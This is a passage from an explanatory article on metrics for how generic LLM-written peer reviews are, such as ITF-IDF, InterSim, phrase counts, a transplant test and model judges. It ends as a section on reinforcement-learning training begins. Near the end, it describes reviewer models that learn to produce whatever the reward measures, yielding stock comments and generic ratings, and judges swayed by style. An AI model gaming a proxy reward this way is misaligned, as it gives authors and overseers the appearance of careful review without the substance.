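| MARG | 4.22 | 13.38% | 23.98% |
| TreeReview without follow-up questions | 4.01 | 26.06% | 19.58% |
| TreeReview without the question tree | 3.76 | 13.49% | 15.76% |
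| Liang and colleagues' prompt | 3.45 | 22.66% | 10.75% |

D'Arcy and colleagues built MARG, a system of several cooperating models. Without the stage that refines its comments, MARG had the highest ITF-IDF of all but the lowest share of comments that matched a human's, at 6%. Refinement more than doubled that share and lowered ITF-IDF. Some of the unmatched comments may have been good points that no human made, but with so few matches it would be rash to assume that most were.

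List length probably also contributed. If matches were roughly one to one, the two percentages for unrefined MARG imply that it made about two and a half times as many comments as the merged human list contained. Liang and colleagues' prompt led to about half as many. If the human list had 12 comments, unrefined MARG's highest possible score would have been about 15, and it reached 36% of that. The highest possible score for Liang and colleagues' prompt would have been about 8, and it reached 44%. By this estimate, the comments from Liang and colleagues' prompt, which scored lowest in the ITF-IDF column, were less repetitive than those from unrefined MARG, which scored highest.

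The rows for TreeReview support the score better. Removing the follow-up questions or the whole question tree lowered both ITF-IDF and the share of matches. Gemini 2.5 Pro, judging full reviews, also rated TreeReview about 12% higher than the best competing method for specificity, which the judge's instructions defined as a focus on the reviewed paper's own issues.

### Comparing reviews of the same submission

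Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Penetration in Scholarly Writing and Peer Review*, adapted ITF-IDF for a different purpose. They wanted to estimate how many reviewers use language models, and looked for features that distinguish model text from human text. One of their measures is SF-IRF (sentence frequency–inverse reference frequency), which scores a sentence $s$ in review $r$ against the other reviews of the same submission:

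$$\text{SF-IRF}(s)=\frac{O_s}{n}\times\log\frac{m}{Q_s}$$

$O_s$ is the soft count of the sentence in its own review, as before, and $n$ is the number of sentences in that review. Now $m$ is the number of other reviews of the paper, and $Q_s$ is the soft count of those reviews that contain something similar to the sentence.

Despite its descent from ITF-IDF, this formula works differently in two ways. It restores the ordinary TF-IDF treatment of repetition, so repeating a sentence within a review raises its score. And it makes no comparison across papers. If two reviewers of the flood paper both notice the Velm in the training and test data, their comments lose credit for matching. If only one of them asks for more datasets, that request counts as distinctive. The hit rate rewards exactly the agreement that SF-IRF penalises. (As printed, the formula also divides by zero when no other review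 has a similar sentence, so in practice it needs some correction.)

Zhou and colleagues used the ReviewCritique reviews of 20 papers, treating the three models' reviews of a paper as one set and the human reviews as another. Sentences in the model reviews scored lower, so the three models resembled one another more than human reviewers of the same paper did. Du and colleagues had already found this with BERTScore, on which pairs of models averaged 70 to 71 and pairs of humans 59. The cause could be stock remarks or real faults, as with the overlap that Kim and colleagues found between AI reviewers. Zhou and colleagues point out that the set-up also exaggerates the contrast, because a paper at a real conference seldom receives three reviews written entirely by models.

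Zhou and colleagues ran a second comparison on meta-reviews of 2,831 ICLR papers from 2019 or earlier, before ChatGPT existed. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3 Opus wrote alternative meta-reviews from the same human reviews, and their sentences again scored lower. The lower scores are weak evidence of generic writing, because a faithful summary of the reviews should resemble them. When Zhou and colleagues tracked their measures in real ICLR reviews and meta-reviews up to 2024, nearly all moved toward the pattern found in the model-written text, though four of the measures for reviews broke the trend in 2023.

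### GPT-5.1 in 2026

The newest model with a published ITF-IDF score appears to be GPT-5.1. In *EGTR-Review*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of using it on 329 papers from ICLR 2017 to 2024. Their own system uses GPT-5.1 in several roles to split the paper into numbered passages, search the literature for evidence on each passage and write the review. They also trained a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, to imitate the last steps.

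| System | ITF-IDF |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, simple prompt | 3.68 |
| GPT-5.1, prompt with a list of review criteria | 3.79 |
| GPT-5.1 with TreeReview's method | 4.78 |
| Small model trained by Qiu and colleagues | 5.14 |
| Qiu and colleagues' full system on GPT-5.1 | 5.47 |

With the same underlying model, TreeReview's method scored 30% higher than the simple prompt, and the full system scored nearly 50% higher. A list of criteria made almost no difference. The specificity of a model's reviews evidently depends a good deal on how people use it, so a low score with a simple prompt doesn't show the limit of what the model can do.

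It would be easy to read 3.68 as a slight improvement on GPT-4's 3.34. The two numbers come from different formulas. Qiu and colleagues replaced the logarithm for repetition within a review with

$$\frac{1}{1+c}$$

where $c$ is the number of other comments in the review with a similarity of at least 0.5. A comment without repeats gets a factor of 1 however long the review is. This repairs two of the faults described above, since a single comment no longer scores zero and longer reviews no longer have a higher ceiling. It also puts the scores on a new scale. If the factor for other papers is still a logarithm, the ceiling for 329 papers is ln 329, or about 5.8.

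| Study | Papers | Text scored | Human score | Model scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | 20 | Sentences of whole reviews | 6.04 | 3.34 to 4.09 |
| *AAAR-1.0* | 993 | Weaknesses | 7.69 | 0.98 to 5.95 |
| *TreeReview* | 80 | Critical comments | None | 3.45 to 5.37 |
| Qiu and colleagues | 329 | Comments | None | 3.68 to 5.47 |

Scores can only be compared within a row, because the ceilings, thresholds and units differ between rows. The similar range of the model scores is therefore a coincidence. Even within a row, the reviewers should have written about the same number of comments. The two later studies didn't score any human reviews, so they can't show whether newer systems have caught up with people on this measure. Researchers could make results much easier to compare by reporting the average of log($m/R$) separately, for a fixed number of papers, because this is the part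 of ITF-IDF that concerns other papers.

Qiu and colleagues checked the accuracy of their reviews for 50 of the test papers. Researchers with reviewing experience broke these reviews into single factual claims and looked for support in the paper or in the literature that the system had retrieved. They found support for 82.3% of the full system's claims and 74.6% of the small model's. The small model's reviews outscored every competing system on ITF-IDF, even though the researchers found no support for about a quarter of their factual claims.

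## Similar wording and repeated phrases across papers

To compute ITF-IDF, researchers split each review into segments and choose how similar two segments must be to count as repeats. Baumann and colleagues skip both steps by comparing whole reviews of different papers and, separately, counting phrases that recur word for word. Neither measure requires anyone to decide whether two comments make the same point, so both are easy to run on thousands of reviews. However, both also pick up similarities in style.

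### The formula and the 60-paper experiment

Baumann and colleagues call their version of cross-paper similarity InterSim. For two papers $p$ and $q$ with sets of reviews $\mathcal{R}(p)$ and $\mathcal{R}(q)$, it is

$$\text{InterSim}(p,q)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}(p)|\,|\mathcal{R}(q)|}\sum_{r\in\mathcal{R}(p)}\sum_{r'\in\mathcal{R}(q)}\text{sim}(r,r')$$

The double sum adds up the cosine similarities between the embeddings of each review of one paper and each review of the other. The reported figure is the average over all pairs of papers.

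The printed formula divides by $|\mathcal{R}(p)|$ alone, which must be a mistake. If two papers had four reviews each and every similarity were 0.47, it would give 16 × 0.47 / 4 = 1.88, but an average of cosines can't exceed 1. All the reported values are well below 1, so the researchers evidently averaged over all pairs of reviews. The mistake doesn't affect the model reviews, because each model wrote only one review per paper.

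The main experiment used 60 randomly chosen ICLR 2026 papers. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each reviewed all of them from the PDF, with the same long prompt. The prompt laid out ICLR's sections, listed seven things to consider, from technical quality to citations, and asked for weaknesses that were "specific and actionable". The experiment compared these reviews with the 238 that the papers had received at the conference.

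The average similarity between reviews of different papers was 0.470 for the human reviewers, 0.553 for Claude and 0.646 for GPT-5.1. (The human group apparently includes every review of these papers. If so, a language model probably wrote some of them, which would if anything narrow the gap.)

Despite these figures, GPT-5.1's reviews did vary by paper. Its review and Claude's review of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.882, compared with 0.646 for two GPT-5.1 reviews of different papers. The embedding therefore depends more on which paper a review is about than on which model wrote it. As with ROUGE, much of this is probably due to the paper's topic.

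### Real reviews from the same conference

Baumann and colleagues also computed cross-paper similarity for all 75,800 reviews of the 19,490 papers under review at ICLR 2026. Pangram, a company that makes an AI-text detector, had labelled 15,899 of these reviews (21%) as fully AI-generated. The other 59,901 were written by people, some with help from AI.

The fully AI-generated reviews had an average similarity of 0.486 to one another, and the rest had an average of 0.467. The table shows how far each group of model reviews exceeded its comparison group:

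| Reviews | Cross-paper similarity | Excess, whole reviews | Excess, weaknesses and questions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, 60 papers | 0.646 | 37.4% | 32.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 60 papers | 0.553 | 17.6% | 22.7% |
| Fully AI-generated, whole conference | 0.486 | 4.1% | 5.1% |

The last column shows the excess after the researchers removed summaries and praise, to test whether model reviews resemble each other only because those sections are formulaic. The excess grew for Claude and for the real AI-generated reviews, and shrank a little for GPT-5.1, so the parts that contain the criticism also resemble each other.

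Cohen's *d* expresses a difference between two averages in standard deviations. For whole reviews, it is 3.55 for GPT-5.1, 1.41 for Claude and 0.29 for the real AI-generated reviews. If the similarities in each group follow a bell curve, a random pair of GPT-5.1 reviews is more alike than a random pair of human reviews about 99% of the time, and a random pair of Claude reviews is 84% of the time. A random pair of the real AI-generated reviews is more alike than a random pair from the rest of the conference 58% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

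The significance tests add little to this. The reported *t* statistic for the real reviews is 3,218, roughly the value you get if you treat all 126 million pairs of AI-generated reviews as independent observations. The pairs aren't independent, because each review belongs to nearly 16,000 of them.

Length accounts for some of the small gap in the real reviews. The AI-generated reviews averaged 507 words and the others 424. When Baumann and colleagues kept only reviews of 261 to 672 words, the averages were 0.480 and 0.471, and *d* fell from 0.29 to 0.14. As they conclude, the effect persists after accounting for length, but it is about half as large.

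The mix of topics doesn't seem to explain the gap. If reviewers in one crowded field used AI more than others, their reviews would be similar because the papers were. The researchers repeated the comparison within each of ICLR's 21 subject areas and found a gap in the same direction every time, although *d* ranged from 0.02 for causal reasoning to 0.45 for infrastructure and systems.

### Counting repeated phrases

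To find out why the model reviews were so similar, Baumann and colleagues extracted every phrase of 6 to 25 words and computed the share of reviews that contained it. These were the most common phrases:

| Reviews | Number | Most common phrase | Share of reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60 | "how does the method handle" | 21.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 60 | "if not, can you comment on" | 13.3% |
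| ICLR, fully AI-generated | 2,000 | "this paper addresses the problem of" | 0.8% |
| ICLR, all others | 2,000 | "advances in neural information processing systems" | 0.5% |

(Claude's phrase has only five words, as do three others on the published list, so the program may have counted punctuation marks as words.)

The contrast between the top and bottom rows is partly due to sample size. Any phrase shared by two of 60 reviews would score 3.3%, several times the highest figure for the real reviews. The experimental reviews were also much longer, at 1,341 words on average, which gave them more room for stock phrases. A fair count would draw 60 real reviews at a time and cut all reviews to the same length. But Claude's phrase appeared in 13 of its 60 reviews and GPT-5.1's in 8, so a fair count is unlikely to remove the whole difference.

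Some of the repeated phrases are not criticisms. The last one in the table is the title of the NeurIPS conference proceedings, which reviewers copy when they cite a paper. GPT-5.1's second most common phrase, "honest discussion of limitations and", is praise. It probably comes partly from the prompt, which included instructions to consider whether authors were honest about their paper's weaknesses and to reward them for being upfront about its limitations.

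Other phrases are closer to stock criticism. The phrase "how sensitive is the method to the choice of" appeared in 13.3% of Claude's reviews and restates the Basin40 comment as a question. In GPT-5.1's reviews, "limited analysis of failure modes and" appeared 10% of the time.

Baumann and colleagues attribute the high cross-paper similarity to generic questions of this kind, but their own figures fit that explanation poorly. Claude reused phrases more than GPT-5.1 did (its five most common phrases averaged 16.7%, against 11.0% for GPT-5.1's), yet its reviews were much less similar to one another. Something else must have raised GPT-5.1's similarity, possibly the length of its reviews. The researchers printed each model's review of their manuscript, and GPT-5.1's is roughly three times as long as Claude's. They found only weak correlations between length and similarity, but they report no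 length-matched comparison for the 60 papers.

### One model against many people

InterSim stands for "inter-paper intra-reviewer similarity", the similarity between one reviewer's reviews of different papers. That describes the figures for GPT-5.1 and Claude but not the human figure, because the 238 human reviews came from many people and nearly every pair compares reviews by two different people.

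Human reviewers also repeat themselves, for example by always opening with the same sentence or asking every author for an ablation. Two reviews by the same person would probably be more alike than two by different people, but the human average includes hardly any pairs by the same person. Each model average includes only pairs by the same model, all written from the same prompt. As with the ITF-IDF scores, part of the gap therefore comes from comparing one writer with many, and would appear even if the model were no more repetitive than a typical person.

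The real reviews support this reading. Reviewers presumably used various models and prompts, and the fully AI-generated reviews had a similarity of only 0.486, compared with 0.553 and 0.646 in the experiment. Their most common phrase appeared in 0.8% of reviews, only slightly more than the 0.5% for the other reviews.

The real gap may be small partly because the comparison group contains AI-assisted reviews, but that can't explain why the AI-generated reviews were so much less similar to one another than those in the experiment. Human reviews that Pangram mislabelled as AI-generated could lower that similarity, but an earlier evaluation of the detector found almost no false alarms on reviews from ICLR 2022. The two remaining explanations are the variety of models and prompts, and the greater length of the experimental reviews.

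Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that their single prompt probably inflated the similarity between reviews of the same paper. They argue that the effect isn't purely an artefact of their setup, because the real reviews also show a gap. That is fair, but the real gap is about a ninth of the gap they found for GPT-5.1 and less than a quarter of the gap for Claude.

Whether the number of writers is a flaw in the comparison depends on the question. Baumann and colleagues want to know what would happen if conferences automated their reviews. If a conference replaced thousands of people with one model and one prompt, authors would receive reviews as uniform as those in the experiment, so a pool of many people is the right comparison. But someone who wants to know whether a model makes more generic comments than a human reviewer does should compare it with one person at a time.

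For that, researchers would need people who had each reviewed several papers. Let $h_p$ and $h_q$ be one person's reviews of papers $p$ and $q$, and let $m_p$ and $m_q$ be a model's reviews of the same two papers. The fair comparison is

$$\text{average of }\text{sim}(m_p,m_q)\;-\;\text{average of }\text{sim}(h_p,h_q)$$

over all pairs of papers that share a human reviewer. The model has to review the same papers because conferences usually assign people papers from their own field. One person's reviews are therefore similar partly because the papers are, and using the same pairs gives the model the same advantage. The reviews should also be about equally long.

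Nobody can predict the human average from the published figures. If it were 0.55 on papers as varied as the 60 in the experiment, Claude would be no more repetitive than an ordinary reviewer and only GPT-5.1 would stand out. ICLR's public reviews are anonymous, so outsiders can't tell which ones share a writer, but the organisers could calculate the average. Outsiders could instead use F1000Research, a publishing platform that prints reviewers' names with their reports.

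Baumann and colleagues compared GPT-5.1's reviews only with its own reviews of other papers, and did the same for Claude. Without generating any new reviews, they could also compare GPT-5.1's review of one paper with Claude's review of another. If the result were close to the human 0.470, the excess would come from each model's own style. If it were close to 0.6, the models would share something that human reviewers lack, although that might just be the prompt both models were given.

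### Whether similar wording means similar criticism

As Baumann and colleagues acknowledge, two reviews could use similar language and criticise different things, or the reverse.

Phrase counts can go wrong in the same two ways. "How does the method handle rivers that freeze in winter?" and "How does the method handle sentences that switch between languages?" are good questions about the flood paper and the translation paper, respectively. Both contain Claude's most common phrase, but neither would fit the other paper. Phrase counts can also miss repetition. "The authors should test the method on more datasets" and "A broader evaluation would strengthen the claims" make nearly the same stock request without sharing a phrase.

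In the same study, Baumann and colleagues tested whether authors could game AI reviewers by having a GPT model rewrite papers to earn higher scores, without any new experiments. The average similarity between the abstracts and introductions of different papers rose from 0.497 to 0.529. This increase of 0.032 is larger than the 0.019 gap between the AI-generated reviews at ICLR and the other reviews. Introductions aren't reviews, and the rewriting sometimes added content, including invented results. Still, it is quite possible that a shared house style explains the entire gap in the real reviews.

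In a more direct test, researchers would have one model rephrase human reviews while keeping every criticism, and would then recompute cross-paper similarity. Any increase would have to come from style. Gusev did this for the overlap in problems between reviewers of the same paper. GPT-6 Luna polished the language of two human reviews for each of 600 ICLR papers from before 2023, which raised their overlap by 0.5 percentage points. When it rewrote each review from an outline of its points, the overlap rose by 0.9 points. So style has little influence on a measure that counts problems. Nobody appears to have published the same test for embeddings of whole reviews.

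Gusev cites *Do AI Reviewers Converge?* (2026), by Hou, Zhang and colleagues, as finding that synthetic reviews are more similar to each other than human reviews are. *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* (2026) reports that training a model on AI-written reviews made its reviews more alike, both for the same paper and across the whole collection. Those experiments compare versions of one family of models, which avoids the problem of comparing one writer with many. But they also rely on embeddings, and according to the paper, the measured differences may be of style rather than substance.

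Scores avoid this problem because they contain no wording. In the 60-paper experiment, the correlation between GPT-5.1's and Claude's scores was 0.49, compared with 0.14 between human reviewers of the same paper. *Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Mueller, 2026) tested panels of up to eight models from different families on 1,404 conference submissions. The models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of human reviewers, and eight models together scored papers only as well as two or three people. Models therefore share judgements as well as phrases. However, these results only cover reviews of the same paper, and two models can both overrate a paper without writing any stock comments about it.

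*How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) compared the weaknesses that three models and human reviewers found in ICLR papers. The models more often criticised missing comparisons with baselines, while the humans more often criticised computing costs. This fits one of GPT-5.1's stock phrases, "there is no comparison to", which appeared in 10% of its reviews. The phrase alone doesn't show whether a comment was generic, because GPT-5.1 could have followed it with "other recent methods" or with the name of a rival method that only this paper should have tested.

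## Asking whether a single comment would fit another paper

A transplant test directly checks whether a comment that begins "there is no comparison to" is generic by seeing if the whole comment would also fit other papers. It can assess each comment individually, whereas hit rates and cross-paper similarity only describe averages.

### How to run the test

1. Choose other papers at graded distances from the comment's own paper. For the flood paper, these could be four papers on river forecasting, four on other topics in machine learning and four on cell biology.
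2. Prepare two versions of the comment, one as written and one with general words in place of identifying names, so that "Basin40" becomes "the dataset". Otherwise a stock complaint can pass as specific because of one noun.
3. Hide the comment's origin. The rater gets a paper and a comment without knowing whether the reviewer wrote it for that paper. The comment's own paper belongs in the pile too, as do real comments on the other papers, or the rater will soon learn to answer "no" every time.
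4. Ask whether the comment makes sense for the paper and, if it does, whether it is true. A request for more datasets makes sense for a paper that already uses twelve, but it is wrong there. The comment fits only if both answers are yes.
5. Report the result for the comment's own paper, and separately the share of other papers that it fits:

$$\text{fit share}=\frac{\text{other papers that the comment fits}}{\text{other papers tried}}$$

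The results might look like this (the numbers are invented, and the last comment is an extra one on the flood paper):

| Comment | Own paper | River forecasting | Other machine learning | Cell biology | Fit share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets comment | Fits | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 50% |
| Velm comment | Fits | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0% |
| Rainfall comment | Doesn't fit | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0% |
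| Basin40 comment, as written | Fits | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 8% |
| Basin40 comment, without the name | Fits | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 50% |
| "Account for melting snow" | Fits | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 25% |

The Basin40 comment is as generic as the datasets comment once the name "Basin40" is removed. The snow comment fits most papers on rivers and no others, so only comparison with the most closely related papers shows that it is generic. Only the own-paper column distinguishes the Velm comment from the rainfall comment.

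Twelve papers are too few to judge any one comment reliably. If a comment fits none of 12 randomly chosen papers, it could still fit up to 22% of the papers they were drawn from (at 95% confidence). Lowering that limit to 5% takes about 60 papers. The rater also has to know each paper well enough to say whether the comment is true of it.

No published study appears to have run this protocol on single peer review comments. Instead, researchers have shown raters one paper and asked them to judge, without seeing others, whether the comment could apply to many.

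### Raters who see only one paper

The idea of asking whether a comment would fit another paper predates most model reviewers. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023) includes a questionnaire for grading whole reviews, which gives "a generic review that is applicable to any paper" as an example of the lowest grade. The other example is a short and dismissive review, so readers can't tell from the grade alone which fault a rater had in mind.

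In their user study of MARG, D'Arcy and colleagues had nine volunteers rate individual review comments. The volunteers, all researchers in natural language processing or human-computer interaction, each uploaded a paper and received three reviews of it written with GPT-4. The reviews came in random order, without labels showing which method had produced them. The volunteers rated each comment as very generic, somewhat generic, somewhat specific or very specific. They also rated its accuracy and said whether it was good, neutral or bad overall.

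One review came from MARG and another from Liang and colleagues' prompt. For the third, GPT-4 received the paper in pieces with a one-line request for feedback, roughly what an author might type into a chatbot.

| Method | Comments per review | Generic comments | Good comments per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-line request | 16.1 | About 60% | 1.7 |
| Liang and colleagues' prompt | 3.9 | 60% | 0.3 |
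| MARG | 17.1 | 29% | 3.7 |

A 60% share of generic comments for Liang and colleagues' prompt is consistent with its steep fall after shuffling, because the result on ICLR papers was compatible with any share from 4% to 65%. The two studies used different papers, so the 60% isn't an estimate of the share in the shuffling test.

The 60% for that prompt comes from only about 35 comments. The difference between its 40% of specific comments and MARG's 71% could be due to chance (*p* = 0.08). The evidence is stronger for the top category, where MARG's comments were rated "very specific" more than three times as often as comments from either of the other methods (*p* = 0.002).

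An automatic check supports the same conclusion. When D'Arcy and colleagues required more specific matches with human comments, the share of human comments covered by Liang and colleagues' prompt dropped sharply, while MARG's share changed little.

A smaller percentage of MARG's comments were generic, but its reviews were so much longer that each contained about five generic comments, compared with two or three from Liang and colleagues' prompt. Six of the nine volunteers called MARG's reviews "way too long". The study included no human reviews, so we can't tell whether 29% is better or worse than a typical reviewer's rate.

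### Putting the question to a model

Newer studies use a model as the judge instead. In *EchoReview*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to review papers, using passages from later papers that discussed the work they cited. To score its reviews, they gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the full paper and the review, and asked whether the review addressed the paper's own problems or made "generic comments that could apply to any paper". Gemini gave a reason and a score from 0 to 10, and the researchers averaged the scores from three runs.

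In a test on 200 papers, Zhang and colleagues report that specificity rose from 5.3 to 5.5 after further training on a dataset based on human reviews. On their scale, scores of 5 and 6 mean acceptable but with obvious limitations. In another test, the judge compared the original model with a version trained only on citations from the first 500 days after a paper appeared. The judge rated the second version's reviews more specific 59.6% of the time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that early citations concentrate on technical details, while later ones raise a wider range of points.

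The judge gives the whole review one score, so a review with one excellent comment and nine stock ones could score the same as a review with ten middling comments. The researchers also had general models such as GPT-5 write reviews for comparison, and told them to quote the paper in each main argument. A stock complaint from these models would therefore include a quote from the paper, which might be enough for the judge to rate it as specific. Human reviews have no specificity scores.

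*RbtAct* (2026) comes closer to a single-comment test. Its judge scores one comment at a time from 1 to 5, and its guidelines for comparing comments list specificity and groundedness as separate criteria.

### Rating how well a comment points to the paper

Many researchers ask only whether a comment is grounded in its own paper, which they can judge without considering other papers. They usually use RevUtil, the dataset and trained judge from Sadallah and colleagues, which has a scale from 1 to 5. Under the version of the guidelines in *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?*, a comment can be fully grounded without naming a section, as long as it discusses a unique aspect of the paper from which the authors can infer which part it addresses.

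Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues (2026), in *PRAIB*, used this judge on reviews of ICLR and NeurIPS papers from 2025, written by people and by five models, including GPT-5. It scored each weakness separately, and the researchers averaged the scores within each review. They then grouped the reviews by how often they mentioned a figure, table, section, equation or similar element:

| References to parts of the paper | Human reviews | Model reviews |
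|---|---|---|
| None | 1.94 | 2.38 |
| 1 | 2.26 | 2.64 |
| 2 to 5 | 2.47 | 2.93 |
| More than 5 | 2.77 | 3.31 |

The models scored higher in every row, by about 0.4 to 0.5 points. If grounding were the same as specificity, their reviews would be less generic than human ones, contrary to what most of the authors in Liang and colleagues' survey thought of GPT-4. But Żurawicki and colleagues advise caution about the gap. Model reviews have a regular structure and refer to the paper explicitly, and the judge may give higher scores for this even when the model has not engaged with the content.

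Their other results support the warning. Human reviews with more than five references scored 0.83 points higher than those with none, but for GPT-5 the difference was only 0.30. DeepSeek's reviews with one reference scored slightly lower than those with none, and the researchers suggest that the model may be naming parts of the paper by formula.

The number of references also depends on the prompt. Across ICLR and NeurIPS papers from 2021 to 2025, Qwen averaged 2.57 references per review with one prompt and 4.96 with a more extensive one, while human reviewers averaged 2.26. The second prompt probably didn't improve Qwen's understanding of the papers as much as it raised the number of references.

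### How reliable the judges are

Şahinuç, Dutta and Gurevych (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Scientific Writing Evaluation*, tested judges against the scores in the RevUtil dataset. GPT-5.2 gave the correct score 59% of the time and o3-mini 60%. A much smaller model that they had trained partly on this dataset reached 71%. These figures cover all the dataset's criteria, including an easy yes-or-no question on which every judge did best, so the average for the five-point scales must be lower. (An error of one point counts the same as an error of four, which makes the judges look somewhat worse than they are.)

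People don't agree very well either. In *Reviewing the Reviewer*, Purkayastha, Wan and colleagues (2026) had four experienced doctoral students label 1,309 sentences from reviews of language processing papers. The 25 fault labels included unexplained complaints that something is unclear and requests for experiments the paper doesn't need. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the students scored 0.78 for where a problem began and ended, but only 0.53 for what kind of problem it was. The best of several open models missed at least 56% of the common problems.

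Judges can also respond to style. Amirshahi, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026), in *Judging a Review by its Cover*, tested this with 674 human reviews from ICLR and NeurIPS and 4,044 rewrites of them by language models. The rewrites kept every judgement, argument and recommendation but changed the wording. To check that the content had stayed the same, three graduate students compared 50 originals with their rewrites, with two students judging each pair. In 94% of their answers, they said both versions would give an author essentially the same feedback.

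GPT-5 mini then scored originals and rewrites on 29 measures of content from four earlier studies. A measure counted as sensitive if its scores shifted by more than chance would explain, and as robust if the average shift was reliably smaller than a fifth of the standard deviation of the changes. Twenty-three measures were sensitive and six were robust. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, 24 of the 29 measures were classified the same way.

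None of the 29 is called specificity, so the study doesn't show directly whether a specificity score would change with the wording. These are the measures that seem closest, with one more for comparison:

| Measure | Scale | Average change after rewriting | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actionability, as a general grade | 0 to 5 | +0.291 | Sensitive |
| Actionability, from the review's separate insights | 0 to 1 | +0.001 | Robust |
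| Relevance | 0 to 5 | +0.012 | Sensitive |
| Use of examples | 0 to 1 | +0.018 | Sensitive |
| Criticism | 0 to 1 | +0.017 | Robust |

Some of the sensitive measures hardly changed. Relevance, for example, rose by about 0.25% of its scale. The measures in the last two rows changed by almost the same amount, but one counts as robust and the other as sensitive because the robustness limit depends on how much each measure varies. The count of 23 therefore overstates the problem for some measures.

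The general grade for actionability is more worrying. It rose by 0.29 points although the advice was the same. That rise is more than half the gap in grounding between human and model reviews in Żurawicki and colleagues' study. The two studies used different judges and criteria, so the comparison is rough, but wording alone could plausibly account for much of that gap.

The bias can also work against polished text. In one of the four earlier studies, the judge compared each review with a human-written one, and its scores for the rewrites fell by as much as 1.19 points out of 10 for analytical depth.

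Amirshahi and colleagues found that the robust measures concern concrete content, such as the separate insights in a review, while broad impressions of quality tended to shift. Purkayastha and colleagues also had more success with concrete questions. They had a model answer ten yes-or-no questions for each kind of problem and trained a simple classifier on the answers. This doubled the best score a language model had achieved alone, on a measure that counts false alarms more heavily than misses. Whether a comment is true of the paper in front of you is a much more concrete question than whether it could apply to many papers, which calls for a broad impression.

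### What moving the comment adds

In an actual transplant, the judge sees the same words with every paper, so a polished style can't produce a difference between the comment's own paper and the others. If the judge is quicker to say that a fluent comment fits, that will happen with the other papers too, which makes the comment look more generic.

Asking whether a comment would fit another paper also stops raters from mistaking truth for specificity. In the MARG study, specific comments had nearly three times higher odds of being fully accurate than other comments. D'Arcy and colleagues offer several possible reasons, one of which is that raters may see a comment as more specific when it is true. Their example is a complaint that a paper compares its method with only one baseline and should add more. This is obviously generic when it is false, but when it is true, a rater may find it specific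 because the reviewer seems to have understood the paper. Trying the complaint on 20 other papers would show that it fits every one with a single baseline.

A rater who sees only one paper must also guess how common a fault is. An expert on river forecasting may know that most papers in that field ignore melting snow, but probably doesn't know how many papers on machine translation test for statistical significance. Moving the comment to other papers and counting how many it fits removes the need to guess.

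The count depends on how well the judge reads the other papers. Many comments say that something is missing, and to confirm this, the judge has to search the whole paper, which models can be surprisingly bad at. While developing MARG, D'Arcy and colleagues deliberately damaged some papers, for instance by deleting a section or adding a claim that the method achieves artificial general intelligence, and their system often failed to notice. A transplant test that uses a model as the judge should include damaged papers of this kind, where the right answer is known.

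### Comments that fit other papers and are still useful

Suppose a medical paper reports that most patients recovered after taking a new drug, and a reviewer writes, "There is no control group." That comment would fit any other study with the same fault. It is also the most important comment the reviewer could make, because the patients might have recovered without the drug. A comment that the vertical axis of Figure 3 has the wrong unit would fit almost no other paper but would matter far less.

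A high fit share can mean that the reviewer is careless or that many papers share a real fault, so it is not a reason to delete a comment. Raters in the MARG study called 19% of the accurate but generic comments good, compared with 57% of the accurate and specific ones. Deleting all the generic comments would have removed some good advice.

Extra detail can make a comment worse. In the study by Kim and colleagues, an expert complained that GPT-5.2 overemphasised each quotation and comment. For one criticism, the expert thought it would have been enough to ask the authors to repeat the simulation with different starting points and random seeds to see how much the results vary. That request would fit thousands of simulation papers, but the expert preferred it to the longer comment GPT-5.2 had written for this one.

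## Using cross-paper tests to train model reviewers

Researchers could also use a specificity score to train a reviewer with reinforcement learning. The model writes several reviews of one paper, a program or a model judge gives each review a score called the reward, and training adjusts the model to write more like the high-scoring reviews. Most of the systems below use a version called GRPO, which compares each review's reward with the average for the same paper. The model learns to produce whatever the reward measures. Suppose a comment earns a point when a human reviewer of the paper also made it. If a request for more datasets earns the point on 30% of papers, and a criticism that takes close reading earns it on 20%, the model will gradually come to favor the request.

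### Rewarding accurate ratings

Zeng, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *ReviewRL*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters to review papers and rate them. Their reward for the rating was

$$R_{\text{rating}}=\exp\left(-\frac{(s-\hat s)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $s$ is the average human rating, $\hat s$ is the model's rating, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the reward shrinks as the two move apart. The model also lost reward if it left out a required part of the review. Otherwise the text had no direct effect, so stock remarks and a good guess at the rating could earn the maximum. Zeng and colleagues found that this reward alone led to "overly generic reviews" without depth or usable advice.

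They added a model judge, which compared each new review with a reference review on points such as accuracy, detail and constructiveness. The model earned 1 if the judge preferred its review and 0 otherwise, and this made up half of the final reward. A different judge then scored reviews of 472 ICLR 2025 papers from 1 to 5:

| Training | Analytical depth | Actionable insights | Correctness of claims |
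|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of example reviews only | 3.99 | 3.97 | 4.18 |
| Then the rating and format rewards | 3.96 | 3.90 | 4.17 |
| Then those rewards and the judge | 4.18 | 4.12 | 4.52 |

The scores in the middle row are barely below those in the top row, so training on ratings seems to have changed the text little. The table doesn't show that this training made the reviews much more generic, but specificity wasn't one of the seven qualities scored. A model judge measured the gains in the bottom row after the reviewer was trained to score well with another model judge, so the gains may partly reflect preferences the two judges share.

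The ratings could also become generic. When the researchers skipped the imitation stage, the model rated nearly every paper around 6.

### Three rewards for engaging with the paper

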